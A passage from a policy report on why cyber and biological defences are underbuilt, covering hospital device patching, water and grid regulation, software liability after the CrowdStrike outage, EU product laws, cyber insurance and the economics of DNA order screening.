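One reason is that manufacturers control the software in their devices. The maker of an infusion pump, which delivers a drug at a set rate, tests its software and hardware together. A hospital engineer who changed the code might alter the dose, and usually has neither the source code nor the equipment to check. The hospital therefore waits for the maker, who may be waiting for someone else. Murphy and Stone describe a case from 2014, after the discovery of Heartbleed, a flaw in a widely used encryption library. The fix was simple, but users of products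 such as industrial controllers had to wait weeks for the maker to add the repaired component, rebuild the product's software, test it and send it out. Products whose makers had gone out of business were never fixed.

US law now puts some pressure on medical device makers. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. To sell a new one, the maker has to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a plan for finding and fixing flaws, make patches available and list the device's software components. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, makers can fix most flaws on a regular schedule but must deal with those that could seriously endanger patients as soon as possible.

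These duties don't cover most old equipment. FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* explains that they apply only to submissions made from 29 March 2023, unless the maker changes an older device in a way that needs a new review. A maker may therefore prefer to leave an old device unchanged. The FDA reissued its guidance in February 2026 without adding technical requirements, according to NSF's *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026). Section 524B also doesn't require hospitals to install patches.

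A flaw in Java, a programming language that much hospital software uses, tested this arrangement in November 2026. Calif, which had also audited PHP, discovered the flaw, and Oracle released a fix on 17 November. Hospital teams then had to find every copy of Java they were running, including copies inside medical devices. Inquisitr's *U.S. hospitals patch Java flaw that could allow remote attacks* (2026) reports that CISA warned that other companies' products might contain copies missing from every inventory. A list of components would show whether a device contains Java, but the law requires one for a pump that reached the market in 2025 and not for a pump from 2015. A day after the fix, the American Hospital Association knew of no harm to hospital operations beyond the effort of responding, but nobody knew how many hospitals had finished.

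Even when a patch exists, a hospital may have to wait to install it because the device is attached to a patient. If a technician has to update 400 pumps by hand at half an hour each, the work takes 200 hours, or five working weeks, plus the time to find each pump and bring a replacement. A scanner can be harder to take out of service, because the hospital may have only one, with a full list of appointments.

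Hospitals sometimes weaken security on purpose. Davy Preuveneers of KU Leuven told Zorz (2026), in *If you can't patch a medical device, change everything around it*, that computers on wards stay logged in for a whole shift, and that doctors can open a record in an emergency and justify it afterwards. A hospital can't make a doctor wait for an allergy record the way a bank can make a customer wait before raising a transfer limit. Preuveneers also said that people work around controls that get in their way. An AI tool that locked a doctor's account for reading unusual records might lead staff to share passwords, which would make the hospital less secure.

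### A national health service had the same trouble

Britain's National Health Service (NHS) is publicly funded and far more centralised than America's fragmented hospitals, but it had similar trouble. Microsoft patched a serious Windows flaw in 2017, two months before the WannaCry ransomware began using it to spread. According to Murphy and Stone, WannaCry still severely degraded the NHS's operations for a day. The attack cost more than $4 billion worldwide, although the attackers collected only about $250,000.

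The comparison is rough because WannaCry wasn't aimed specifically at hospitals, and one outbreak can't show whether the NHS usually patches faster than American hospitals. The comparison still suggests that public funding alone isn't enough. A central body can save hospitals from arranging separate contracts, but somebody still has to update each hospital's machines.

### A rule that keeps moving

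The main US rule on hospital security comes from the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), which protects patient records. In January 2025 the health department proposed a stricter version of HIPAA's Security Rule in response to a large rise between 2018 and 2023 in breaches affecting 500 or more people (Bourque, 2026, *HIPAA Security Rule Amendments Now Projected for July 2027*). One provision would give hospitals 15 days to patch a critical flaw once a patch exists.

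In September 2025 the government expected to finish the rule in May 2026. Its 2026 agenda moved the rule to a list of "long-term actions" with a new date of July 2027, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026). Another law firm's alert, Clark Hill's *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda* (2026), notes that such dates are estimates and the existing rule stays in force.

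A 15-day patching deadline would give hospitals a strong reason to buy tools that find and install patches, but hospitals short of money have a reason to wait while the rule is uncertain. The deadline would help less with old devices, because it can't force manufacturers to write patches for them.

More broadly, Tully complains that health regulation concentrates on keeping patient data private and neglects keeping services running. Rules that mainly address data theft will steer hospitals towards tools that prevent it rather than tools that keep emergency departments open. Dameff adds that the breach reports hospitals file contain too little information for researchers to work out how best to help.

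### UPGRADE: testing patches on copies of devices

ARPA-H is trying to shorten the technical steps through UPGRADE, which it launched with a promise of more than $50 million for automated hospital defences. It announced ten teams on 20 November 2025. The initial commitment is up to $43 million and depends on each team meeting its milestones, according to ARPA-H's *UPGRADE launches to fortify medical devices against cyber threats*.

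The plan has four parts: software that manages fixes across a hospital, detailed simulations of medical devices called digital twins, automatic detection of flaws, and automatic production of defences. If the system found a flaw in a pump, it would produce several possible fixes, such as a patch or a network change that blocks the dangerous message. Staff could test each fix on the pump's digital twin without taking a pump from a patient. They would check whether the simulated pump still delivered the right dose, then install the safest fix.

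Most of the projects address obstacles that hospitals face. Northeastern University is building digital twins of devices across an entire hospital system, so that staff can see how a patch would affect care. Trail of Bits, a security company, is building an AI system that creates and checks several remedies for each flaw. Siemens Healthineers makes medical equipment, which may matter more than any technical idea, because a manufacturer can approve a patch that an outside team can only suggest.

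The projects at HRL, a research laboratory, and Hawksbill look less useful now. Both are building tools that find security flaws by imitating expert hackers. That made sense when ARPA-H designed the programme, but general-purpose AI models have since made flaws much easier to find, and hospitals already have more known flaws than they can fix.

An earlier ARPA-H project promised Systems & Technology Research up to $16 million for automated patching of medical devices, according to FedScoop's *ARPA-H announces up to $50 million for six health data security projects*. It was intended for device makers and security companies, whereas UPGRADE is for hospitals' own staff. UPGRADE therefore brings the tools closer to where patches stall, but a hospital still needs the device maker's cooperation.

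ARPA-H wants hospitals to secure vulnerable equipment "in days instead of months", but there seem to be no published results yet. The key figure will be the time from discovering a flaw to repairing it on real devices in ordinary hospitals, including small ones without a research team.

### Why a water plant waits for an outage

Utilities run pumps with small computers called controllers, which start a pump when the level in a tank drops below a set mark. Much of this operational technology is old. In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony from the Government Accountability Office, Hinchman (2026) describes equipment that predates today's threats and is often incompatible with modern security software. Utilities have also connected controllers to the internet so that operators can run distant pumps from one place, which gives attackers a route to machines that used to be isolated.

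To update a controller, a technician usually has to stop it, load the new software, restart it and check that every valve and alarm still responds. Meanwhile, staff have to work the pumps by hand or let the tank run down. Suppose the tank holds eight hours' supply on a winter night but three on a summer afternoon, and the update takes four hours, including time to restore the old version if something fails. A technician relying on the tank can safely do the update only in months when demand is lower. At a power station that stops for maintenance once a year, a patch that arrives the week after the stop may wait nearly 12 months.

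Hospitals and utilities have good reason to be cautious. Somebody can restart an office computer that fails after an update, but when a water controller fails, pressure in the pipes can drop far enough for dirty water to seep in.

But some of the most useful changes don't require an outage. An operator can replace a default password or take a control panel off the public internet in a few minutes, yet federal staff told Hinchman's office that a lack of such basic precautions was a significant problem for water systems. In those cases, the work goes undone because nobody has the time or knowledge to do it, or nobody has been told to.

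Being able to work without computers also helps. In November 2023 a group linked to Iran hacked several organisations, including a water system in Pennsylvania. Workers there stopped pumping at one station and ran the system by hand. A utility that replaced its last experienced operators with automatic controls could no longer do this.

### Forty thousand small water systems

The United States has nearly 49,500 community water systems, which serve the same people all year. The Congressional Research Service reports that 81 per cent of them serve 3,300 people or fewer. These small systems number about 40,000 and have about 23 million customers in total, or fewer than 600 each on average.

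Security costs much more per person in a small town. Suppose a detector and someone to read its alarms cost $20,000 a year. Each household would pay nearly $90 a year in a town of 570 people, or about 230 households, but about 50 cents in a city of 100,000. Small towns also have to meet clean-water rules that carry legal penalties, and Hinchman says these can take priority over cybersecurity in the budget.

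The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has limited power to change that. A federal law requires drinking-water systems with more than 3,300 customers to assess their risks, including risks to their computers, and to prepare an emergency plan. They must certify to the EPA that they have done so and review the work every five years. All of this is voluntary for smaller systems. The EPA has told the Government Accountability Office that it has no cybersecurity assessment requirement for small drinking-water systems or for wastewater plants, and little authority to create one.

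In March 2023, the EPA told states to check the security of operational technology during their regular inspections of water systems. Opponents sued, arguing that the agency had skipped the required procedure and exceeded its powers. The EPA withdrew the instruction that October.

Large water systems don't always meet the rules that do apply. In 2024 the EPA said that more than 70 per cent of the systems it had inspected since September 2023 violated basic requirements of the law. Inspectors may have chosen systems they already suspected, and a missing document doesn't prove that a plant is easy to hack. The EPA's inspector general found more direct evidence of weak security that year. An assessment of 1,062 systems that each served at least 50,000 people found critical or high-risk weaknesses at 97, which together served about 26.6 million people.

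Repairing those 97 systems would therefore protect more people than reaching all 40,000 small ones. Water systems are mostly not connected to each other, so a poorly protected village doesn't usually endanger the next city, and the weakest-link model doesn't fit well. It makes sense to start with the large systems, although that doesn't help the village.

### The electricity grid has binding rules

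Electricity is different because an attack on a transmission network can affect several states. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes security standards for the interconnected grid, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission oversees them. Several water associations want a similar body for their industry.

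Under the CIP standards, a utility has to identify its important control systems, record what software they run and keep evidence for auditors. CIP-007 gives it 35 days to decide whether a new security patch applies to its equipment, then another 35 days to install the patch or write a plan for reducing the risk in some other way. This lets a utility block the vulnerable connection now and plan to install the patch at the station's next shutdown.

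The paperwork offers some protection, since Equifax lost its data through an application that its staff had forgotten. But it also discourages the use of some AI tools. If a vendor improves a detector every week and the detector runs on covered equipment, the utility may have to record a change every week.

NERC wrote its standards for equipment that a utility can list, lock up and inspect, so cloud services fit them badly. If a detector runs on a cloud company's servers and can reach the control network, the utility may have to account for machines it has never seen and people it doesn't employ. Many utilities would rather run such a tool on site. A vendor can offer this if its tool uses an open-weight model, but may not be able to if the tool depends on a model in a lab's own data centre.

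Utilities also have to consider how they will recover the cost. A privately owned electricity company usually asks a state commission to approve its prices, often at intervals of several years. The commission normally lets the company earn a return on equipment, but only recover its running costs. If the company spends $2 million on new controllers and the commission allows a 9 per cent return, it earns $180,000 in the first year on top of getting its money back. A detector on a $200,000 annual subscription earns it nothing, and if the subscription starts just after a pricing decision, the money may come out of profits until the next one. The company may therefore choose new hardware even when the subscription would protect customers better.

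A town-owned water system has no shareholders, but its council has to vote to raise bills to pay for security that customers will notice only if it fails.

### What has raised uptake

Direct help has produced some measured results. EPA (2026) reported that in 2025 it found weaknesses at 277 water systems and worked with each on a solution, such as better login checks or stricter limits on access. It counted 350 eliminated vulnerabilities. The agency also offers free assessments and advice.

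These figures come from a press release that promotes the agency's work. They don't show how serious the 350 flaws were or how many would have disappeared without help. The 277 systems are also less than 1 per cent of the country's community water systems. Still, the EPA counted removed flaws, which is a better measure than downloads of a free tool. If the method works, the number of people available to do it limits how many systems it can reach.

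That number may fall. Hinchman says the administration's 2027 budget request would cut CISA's infrastructure assessments and related security work by about 42 per cent from their 2026 level, and its work with operators and other agencies by about 65 per cent. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress has created programmes to support technical help and advanced technology at water systems without providing specific funding for those programmes.

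Sharing staff would let the same help reach more towns. If one analyst who costs $120,000 a year monitored detectors for 50 towns, each would pay $2,400, far less than the $20,000 in the earlier example. The best evidence for this approach is the PHP emergency, in which web hosts and Cloudflare protected many site owners at once, although it comes from another industry. Volunteers could also help small utilities with passwords and exposed control panels, but before-and-after figures are hard to find for both volunteer schemes and shared regional staff.

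Shared services also create a risk, because an attacker who broke into the analyst's computer might get into the systems of 50 towns. The Congressional Research Service raises the same worry about proposals to make utilities send their risk assessments to a central body, which would then hold a list of every weak point.

### Which delays protect people?

Waiting to install a patch is sometimes sensible, and a rough calculation can help show when. Suppose an untested patch has a 2 per cent chance of disabling a ward's pumps for one day, an expected loss of 0.02 days. Testing it first takes a month, during which there is a 0.5 per cent chance of an attack that disables the pumps for 14 days, an expected loss of 0.07 days. The hospital should install the patch now because the expected loss from waiting is larger.

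But suppose the hospital can put the pumps on a separate network in an afternoon, and this cuts the chance of an attack to a tenth. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.007 days, so the hospital should test the patch first. Isolating a device is therefore often the best answer when a patch is late or doesn't exist. If AI makes attacks more likely, as Murphy and Stone expect, hospitals will have to isolate more devices or test patches faster.

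Most of the barriers are partly useful and partly waste:

| Barrier | When it protects people | When it only causes delay |
|---|---|---|
| The maker controls the software | A wrong change could alter a drug dose | The maker has closed or stopped supporting the device |
| Testing before installation | The test catches a patch that stops a pump | Each hospital repeats the same test on the same model |
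| Security review of a vendor | The review finds a way in for attackers | Every hospital asks the vendor the same questions |
| Waiting for an outage | The tank would run dry during the update | The change is only a new password |
| Records of software | Staff can find every machine that needs a patch | Staff record minor updates to a tool that can't affect the controls |

Hospitals and utilities could avoid much of the repeated testing by accepting each other's results. If one hospital has tested a patch on a particular pump, another could check that its pumps are the same model with the same settings, try the patch on one, and then update the rest. Many would hesitate to rely on someone else's test because they might still be held responsible for the outcome.

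## Who pays when software is insecure or an AI-written fix breaks something?

Fear of blame slows automatic repair, just as it stops one hospital from relying on another's tests. People usually get more blame for a patch that breaks something than for a flaw they left open, and contracts and laws can widen or narrow that difference.

### Blame for acting and blame for waiting

In an invented example, a parcel company has a serious flaw in its booking system. If the IT manager leaves the flaw open for a month while staff test a patch, there is a 2 per cent chance of a break-in that would cost $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000. If an AI tool writes and installs a patch tonight, there is a 0.5 per cent chance of a crash that would cost $400,000, an expected loss of $2,000, so the company should use the tool.

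The manager may not. A break-in looks like the attackers' fault, and plenty of other companies were behind with their patches that month. A crash looks like the fault of whoever switched the tool on. If the manager bears a share a of the loss from a break-in and a share b of the loss from a bad patch, using the tool makes sense for the manager only when

b × $2,000 < a × $20,000

If a is zero, the manager will never use the tool unless it is perfect, so cutting its error rate tenfold wouldn't change that decision. But in this example the manager makes the right choice once a is more than a tenth of b, so a small penalty for neglect could increase adoption more than a much better tool would.

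A software maker whose contract disclaims liability for customers' losses suffers only some damage to its reputation when a customer is hacked. Making it liable would add customers' losses to L, the potential loss in Gordon and Loeb's formula for security spending, and so raise the amount worth spending on tools that find flaws before release.

A single mistake by the vendor of a patching tool can hit every customer at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each pay the vendor $20,000 a year, and a bad update crashes all their systems, costing each company $400,000. The total loss is $400 million, or 20 years of the vendor's revenue. Full liability might drive a small vendor out of the market. It might also persuade the vendor to send each update to ten customers first, which would limit the loss to $4 million if the fault showed up there. Or the vendor could have the tool only recommend patches,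 leaving the decision to a manager at each customer who may be nervous about approving them.

### The CrowdStrike outage

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that uses AI to look for signs of attack on individual computers. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that expected 21 pieces of input when the program supplied only 20. Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. Falcon loads when Windows starts, so many machines crashed again at every restart. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many computers by hand. The update affected more than eight million machines, according to Fortune (2024).

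The faulty CrowdStrike update is a close precedent for a bad automatic patch, because Falcon had deep access to customers' machines and CrowdStrike could change the software without asking them. Nobody has suggested that AI wrote the update.

Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion in the CrowdStrike outage. Delta, the worst-hit US airline, cancelled about 7,000 flights. Gizmodo reports that Delta put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blame Delta's slow recovery on outdated systems and a refusal to accept help.

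Delta may recover very little of what it claims from CrowdStrike. Their 2022 contract limits what either side can owe and excludes indirect losses. According to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, CrowdStrike's lawyer expects the contract to cap any liability in the single-digit millions, which would be less than 2 per cent of Delta's claim.

Delta sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. In May 2025 a Georgia judge dismissed part of the case but let Delta try to prove gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake (Reuters, *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights*, 2025). Delta argues that CrowdStrike would have found the error by trying the update on a single computer. The judge also allowed a claim of computer trespass, because Delta says it had opted out of automatic updates. American courts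 are often unwilling to enforce a liability limit against gross negligence, so the gross negligence claim looks like Delta's best chance of recovering more than the contract allows. The judge was not persuaded by Delta's general arguments for doing so. In a report covering the quarter to April 2026, CrowdStrike (2026) said that the two sides were still exchanging evidence.

Most of the other suits have failed. According to CrowdStrike (2025), a federal court dismissed the passengers' class action in June 2025 because the Airline Deregulation Act overrides state-law claims about airline services. In *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2026), the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal without giving reasons, and the passengers asked the full court to reconsider. Shareholders lost their case in January 2026 and did not appeal.

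By the end of April 2026, the outage had cost CrowdStrike about $196 million after insurance, counting the two earlier years' expenses in its *Commitments and Contingencies*. That is under 4 per cent of Parametrix's estimate of the damage, and much of it presumably went to lawyers. CrowdStrike's settlement offers to customers were too small to affect its results, and its insurers cover them. Even so, the company now releases such updates in stages and lets customers choose when to take them. It made those changes without losing a case, although a $500 million lawsuit may have influenced the decision.

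### American law rewards preparation more than speed

Delta's contract is typical of the American software industry, where companies usually promise little about their products and set a low limit on damages. Courts generally enforce such terms between businesses. Many states also bar one company from suing another for negligence when the only harm is financial. In 2023 the Biden administration proposed shifting more liability to software makers, but Congress did not pass such a law.

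Several states have instead passed safe harbours, which protect companies that follow recognised security practice. Under Ohio's 2018 law, a company has a defence against certain data-breach lawsuits if its written security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Connecticut's 2021 law protects such companies only from punitive damages, as does a 2025 Texas law for businesses with fewer than 250 employees. A 2021 amendment to the law behind HIPAA's penalties requires the health department to consider whether a hospital had recognised practices in place for the previous 12 months.

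None of these laws requires an AI tool. A safe harbour reduces a, the cost of a break-in, but not b, the cost of a bad patch, because a crash caused by a patch isn't a data breach. These laws could therefore make the parcel company's manager more cautious about automatic patching, unless the company's framework required quick patches. A law that also protected anyone who promptly installed a properly tested patch would reduce b. There is little published evidence on whether the existing laws have reduced breaches.

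### Europe's two new laws

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and applies in stages. The rules for the bodies that check products have applied since 11 June 2026, and the reporting duties since 11 September 2026. The rest, including the requirement to handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's support period, will apply from 11 December 2027.

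A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product now has 24 hours to send an early warning to the authorities and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These duties also cover products already on the market. A failed attempt, such as the one Amazon recorded against PHP in October, may not trigger the reporting duties, because the Act requires reliable evidence that somebody has exploited the flaw.

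From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to report flaws they find in open-source components to whoever maintains them, and share any fix they have written. Maintainers could then receive more finished fixes, but also more reports of the kind that already overwhelm them.

The Act doesn't cover volunteers who publish code without making money from it, or people who contribute to a project for which they are not responsible. It does cover open-source stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use, but their duties are lighter than those of commercial manufacturers. Stewards need a documented security policy, must cooperate with the authorities and have some reporting duties, but they can't be fined. The maximum fine for a manufacturer is €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

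The other law, the European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, 2024), lets injured people claim compensation. It counts software as a product and applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. If the maker of a home insulin pump fails to send out a necessary security update, and an attacker changes the dose and harms the patient, the patient can claim against the maker. The maker can't avoid liability by blaming the attacker or relying on a disclaimer in the contract.

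The most important provision for defensive tools covers products whose very purpose is to prevent damage. A court deciding whether such a product is defective must consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. A home security program that misses an attack could therefore count as defective, and so could one that crashes the computer. This gives vendors a reason to avoid both kinds of mistake, which most software contracts do not.

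The directive would not have helped Delta, though, because only individuals can claim under it. Their claims are limited to death, injury, damaged property or lost data, excluding property and data used solely for professional purposes. The directive therefore does little to cover the business losses that make up most of the cost of an outage.

A maker can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. As AI makes flaws easier to find, a maker that never scanned its code should find this defence harder to use. Courts have not yet ruled on this.

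### What insurers pay for and what they ask for

Insurance can spread these losses, and insurers can insist on better security. United Airlines had up to $200 million of cyber cover above the first $50 million, which it bore itself. Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) reports that the airline put its covered loss from the CrowdStrike outage at $113.7 million and says seven insurers paid. An eighth, Homesite, refused to pay $5 million. They disagree over $20.4 million that United spent on meals, hotels and other compensation for stranded passengers. Homesite has asked a court to rule that it owes nothing. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* summarises Homesite's argument that third parties have already compensated United in full.

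Most victims had less protection. Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the $5.4 billion.

Cyber insurers commonly ask applicants about two-factor authentication, backups and endpoint detection software such as Falcon. Because endpoint detectors now use machine learning, insurers already push companies towards one kind of AI defensive tool, and some charge less if a customer pays for round-the-clock monitoring. There seems to be no public example of an insurer requiring an AI system that writes patches or offering a discount for one. An insurer would want years of claims data before lowering its price, and few organisations have let such systems install patches unattended for that long.

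In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that let insurers exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These policies cover claims by other people, so the exclusions matter more to the vendor of a patching tool than to the company that buys it. Insurers also have reason to worry about widely used tools, because one bad update could produce thousands of claims at once.

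CrowdStrike offers a limited warranty that pays some of the costs if a customer of its fully managed service suffers a breach, and has bought insurance to cover those payments. Such a warranty could help buyers who can't tell good detectors from bad, because it would be expensive for a vendor with a poor product. The company says it has had no material costs from its warranties and similar promises, which could mean the service works well or the conditions are strict.

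### Would more liability produce more defence?

In *d/acc*, Buterin places liability first on users, because they decide what an AI system does, then on the companies that offer it as a service and the developers who build it. Many users could not pay for a catastrophe, so he wants someone with more money to share the liability. He also suggests making the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI system takes it over, for instance by hacking, and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A university would then pay part of the damage if an AI system used its poorly protected servers to attack a power grid. This would give every owner of a large computer system or biology laboratory a reason to buy better defences.

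In the parcel company's terms, this raises *a* for people who neglect their systems. It would also give the clinic in the weakest-link example more at stake. But a clinic with $200,000 in the bank can't pay a $50 million judgment, so it will act as if it had only $200,000 at risk. Compulsory insurance might fix that if insurers could tell which clinics were careful. No country seems to have tried Buterin's rule, and the CrowdStrike case supports him only in part, because it shows that a vendor may bear little of the loss under an ordinary contract but may improve its procedures anyway.

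Open-source developers worry about getting legal duties without the money to meet them. The EU has addressed the worst of that worry by exempting unpaid volunteers from the Act's requirements and the directive's liability. Foundations still have work to do. The PHP Foundation's *Impact and Transparency Report 2025* shows that the developer who led its long security investigations also represented it in a working group on complying with the Act. Those meetings took time away from work on PHP's flaws, although the report doesn't give the number of hours. The foundation had substantially fewer sponsors that year, but total donations rose from about $684,000 to $731,000, so there is no sign yet that the Act has driven donors away or attracted many new ones.

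The two EU laws might later bring in some money for the maintainers of free code. Both make companies responsible for the free code they put in their products, so a well-maintained library is worth more to each company. A company could still decide that it is cheaper to repair its own copy or wait for a competitor to pay the maintainer.

Some economists and lawyers expect firms to spend the money on paperwork. The best evidence is *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), for which Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators. They found that after a breach, lawyers often discourage written reports and recommendations because an opponent might obtain them in court. The company then finds it harder to learn what went wrong. Anderson's account of vendors looking for lenient testing laboratories also supports this view.

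Firms are most tempted to rely on paperwork where the law rewards a documented security programme, as Ohio's does. Paperwork helps less when a firm's liability depends on whether a customer was harmed, because it doesn't repair a faulty product such as an insulin pump. The Cyber Resilience Act has elements of both approaches. Its reports should at least give regulators the dates on which manufacturers learned of an attack and released a fix, so by 2028 regulators could check whether fixes had become faster or manufacturers had only produced more paperwork.

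## Is biological defence underbuilt for the same reasons?

Biological defence is underbuilt partly for the same reasons. A DNA synthesis company that turns away a dangerous order protects millions of people who will never be its customers, so its incentive is as weak as that of a bank asked to repair a shared software library. Biological defence also faces problems that software doesn't. Hardly anyone wants to buy vaccines and drugs for future outbreaks until people fall ill, and they can't be copied for free.

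### Who pays to check a DNA order?

A company that screens DNA orders can check the customer as well as the sequence. Staff look at the customer's employer and publications, and check for sanctions. If something looks odd, a specialist reviews the order and may ask the customer to explain it.

The sequence check is cheap. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a field guide by staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, points to free tools and argues that companies can no longer use cost as a reason to skip the check. Checking customers costs more because people do most of it by hand. IFP cites a study in which human review cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. A typical gene-length order sells for $70 to $210, so for a customer who orders once, the human check costs 7 to 20 per cent of the price and the AI-assisted check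 less than 2 per cent.

A cheaper AI screening tool would still give a company no financial reason to start screening orders. Suppose (the figures are invented) two companies sell the same gene for $100 and make $10 on each sale. One spends $5 an order on screening, so it must either accept half the profit or charge $105 and lose the customers who compare prices. The other keeps the $5 and, as far as it can tell, loses nothing. An AI tool that cut the cost of screening to 50 cents would make the first company's disadvantage much smaller but wouldn't remove it.

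IFP calls the benefits of screening "essentially a positive externality". Companies see little risk because no one is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA, and without good records investigators would struggle to trace misused DNA to its maker. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) also complained that the market favours companies that don't pay for screening.

Many companies screen orders anyway. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which account for most of the world's capacity, follow a common protocol. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026), which argues for a mandate, cites an expert estimate that 20 per cent of orders still go unscreened. It also reports that people in the industry fear a near miss could ruin everyone's reputation. That fear probably affects large, well-known companies more than small ones.

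Most DNA orders can be screened even if most companies do not screen, because about four companies control much of the bulk market, while roughly 200 worldwide sell gene-length DNA. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80 per cent of companies to screen by 2030. Its staff reject the idea that screening is a pure weakest-link problem. They compare it with LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car thefts fell sharply in American cities that adopted LoJack, even though fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it, because thieves couldn't tell which ones did.

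In Sentinel Bio's own model, screening does little good while few companies take part, and the benefit rises quickly once coverage passes 50 or 60 per cent. If that is right, persuading companies one at a time buys almost nothing for years, and the early volunteers bear the cost meanwhile. The model comes from advocates of a mandate, and somebody planning mass murder may not behave like a car thief. But RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) also has benefits growing disproportionately with coverage:

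| Policy across the EU | Estimated net benefit to society per year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU funding | €1.1 billion |
| Screening required by law | €4.6 billion |

RAND estimates that a legal requirement would avoid about €6 in losses per €1 spent. A British analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, which both IFP and Hovde and colleagues cite, estimated £3.50 per £1. Sentinel Bio commissioned the RAND study, though RAND says its funders have no influence over findings. A larger problem is that both estimates depend on guesses about the frequency of a kind of disaster that has never happened. The ranking of the three policies is more credible than the estimates in billions.

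### The rules in late 2026

The US government published voluntary guidance on nucleic acid screening in 2010 and later made screening a condition of federal research funding. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026), an executive order in mid-2025 revoked that condition and left future policy uncertain. The White House issued a replacement on 5 November 2026, 15 months after its own deadline.

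Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* describes the main change as a move away from letting suppliers vouch for themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening systems, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, which must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. A grantee that breaks the rules can lose its funding and stay ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

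The policy comes into full force in October 2027 and doesn't bind privately funded buyers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological risks, argues in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers with only private customers still have little reason to pay for screening. A later administration could also rewrite the policy, and NIST's duties depend on money that Congress may not provide. Drew Endy of Stanford says NIST has a lot to do in very little time with no certainty of funding (*Science*, quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). As a result, toolmakers could be ready while the government lacks the money to test their tools.

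Congress could make screening mandatory for every company that sells synthetic DNA. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would have the Commerce Department write binding rules. NTI wants Congress to merge it with a House bill and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. The industry is not the obstacle, as many of its leaders support a mandate. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) announced an open letter asking for one, whose signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and leaders of American companies that make DNA. Companies that already screen have a commercial reason to sign, since a law would impose the same costs on their competitors.

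Europe is further behind. The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. Internet Info Agency's *UK Plans Legislation to Regulate AI-Driven Gene Synthesis Amid Biosecurity Concerns* (2026), a thinly sourced article, reported in August that ministers were considering a law. RAND found that screening in the EU was largely voluntary and uneven. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would introduce common screening and reporting duties, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

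US research funding may change European screening practice before European law does. IFP staff spoke to a German provider that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects access to the American market to spread screening without a treaty. One company is weak evidence, but the incentive is clear.

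A mandate would also help the people who build screening tools. Nearly all the DNA companies and customers interviewed by Hovde and colleagues named uncertainty about what counts as "good enough" screening as the biggest cost. Several researchers wanted to sell new AI-based methods but said the unsettled rules made it harder to raise money. Under a mandate, tools that pass NIST's tests would have buyers who need them, whereas companies selling detectors to water plants have to persuade each buyer that a detector is worth having.

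The usual objection is regulatory capture, meaning that big companies welcome rules that small competitors can't afford. Hovde and colleagues answer that free tools exist and that small firms mostly sell difficult sequences, which cost far more to manufacture than to screen. This is persuasive for the sequence check but less so for customer checks and records, where the burden would fall on a five-person company. Cheap AI checking would help small companies most.

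So screening fails at purchase, or at use for the tools that are free. By IFP's count, fewer than 50 people in the world work full-time on fixing this.

### Who pays to notice a new disease?

Most disease monitoring looks for pathogens that doctors already know. To find an unfamiliar one, a laboratory can sequence all the genetic material in wastewater or in a swab from a patient nobody can diagnose. Software then separates known sequences from unknown ones and flags anything that is spreading. Narrow AI tools are well suited to this sorting.

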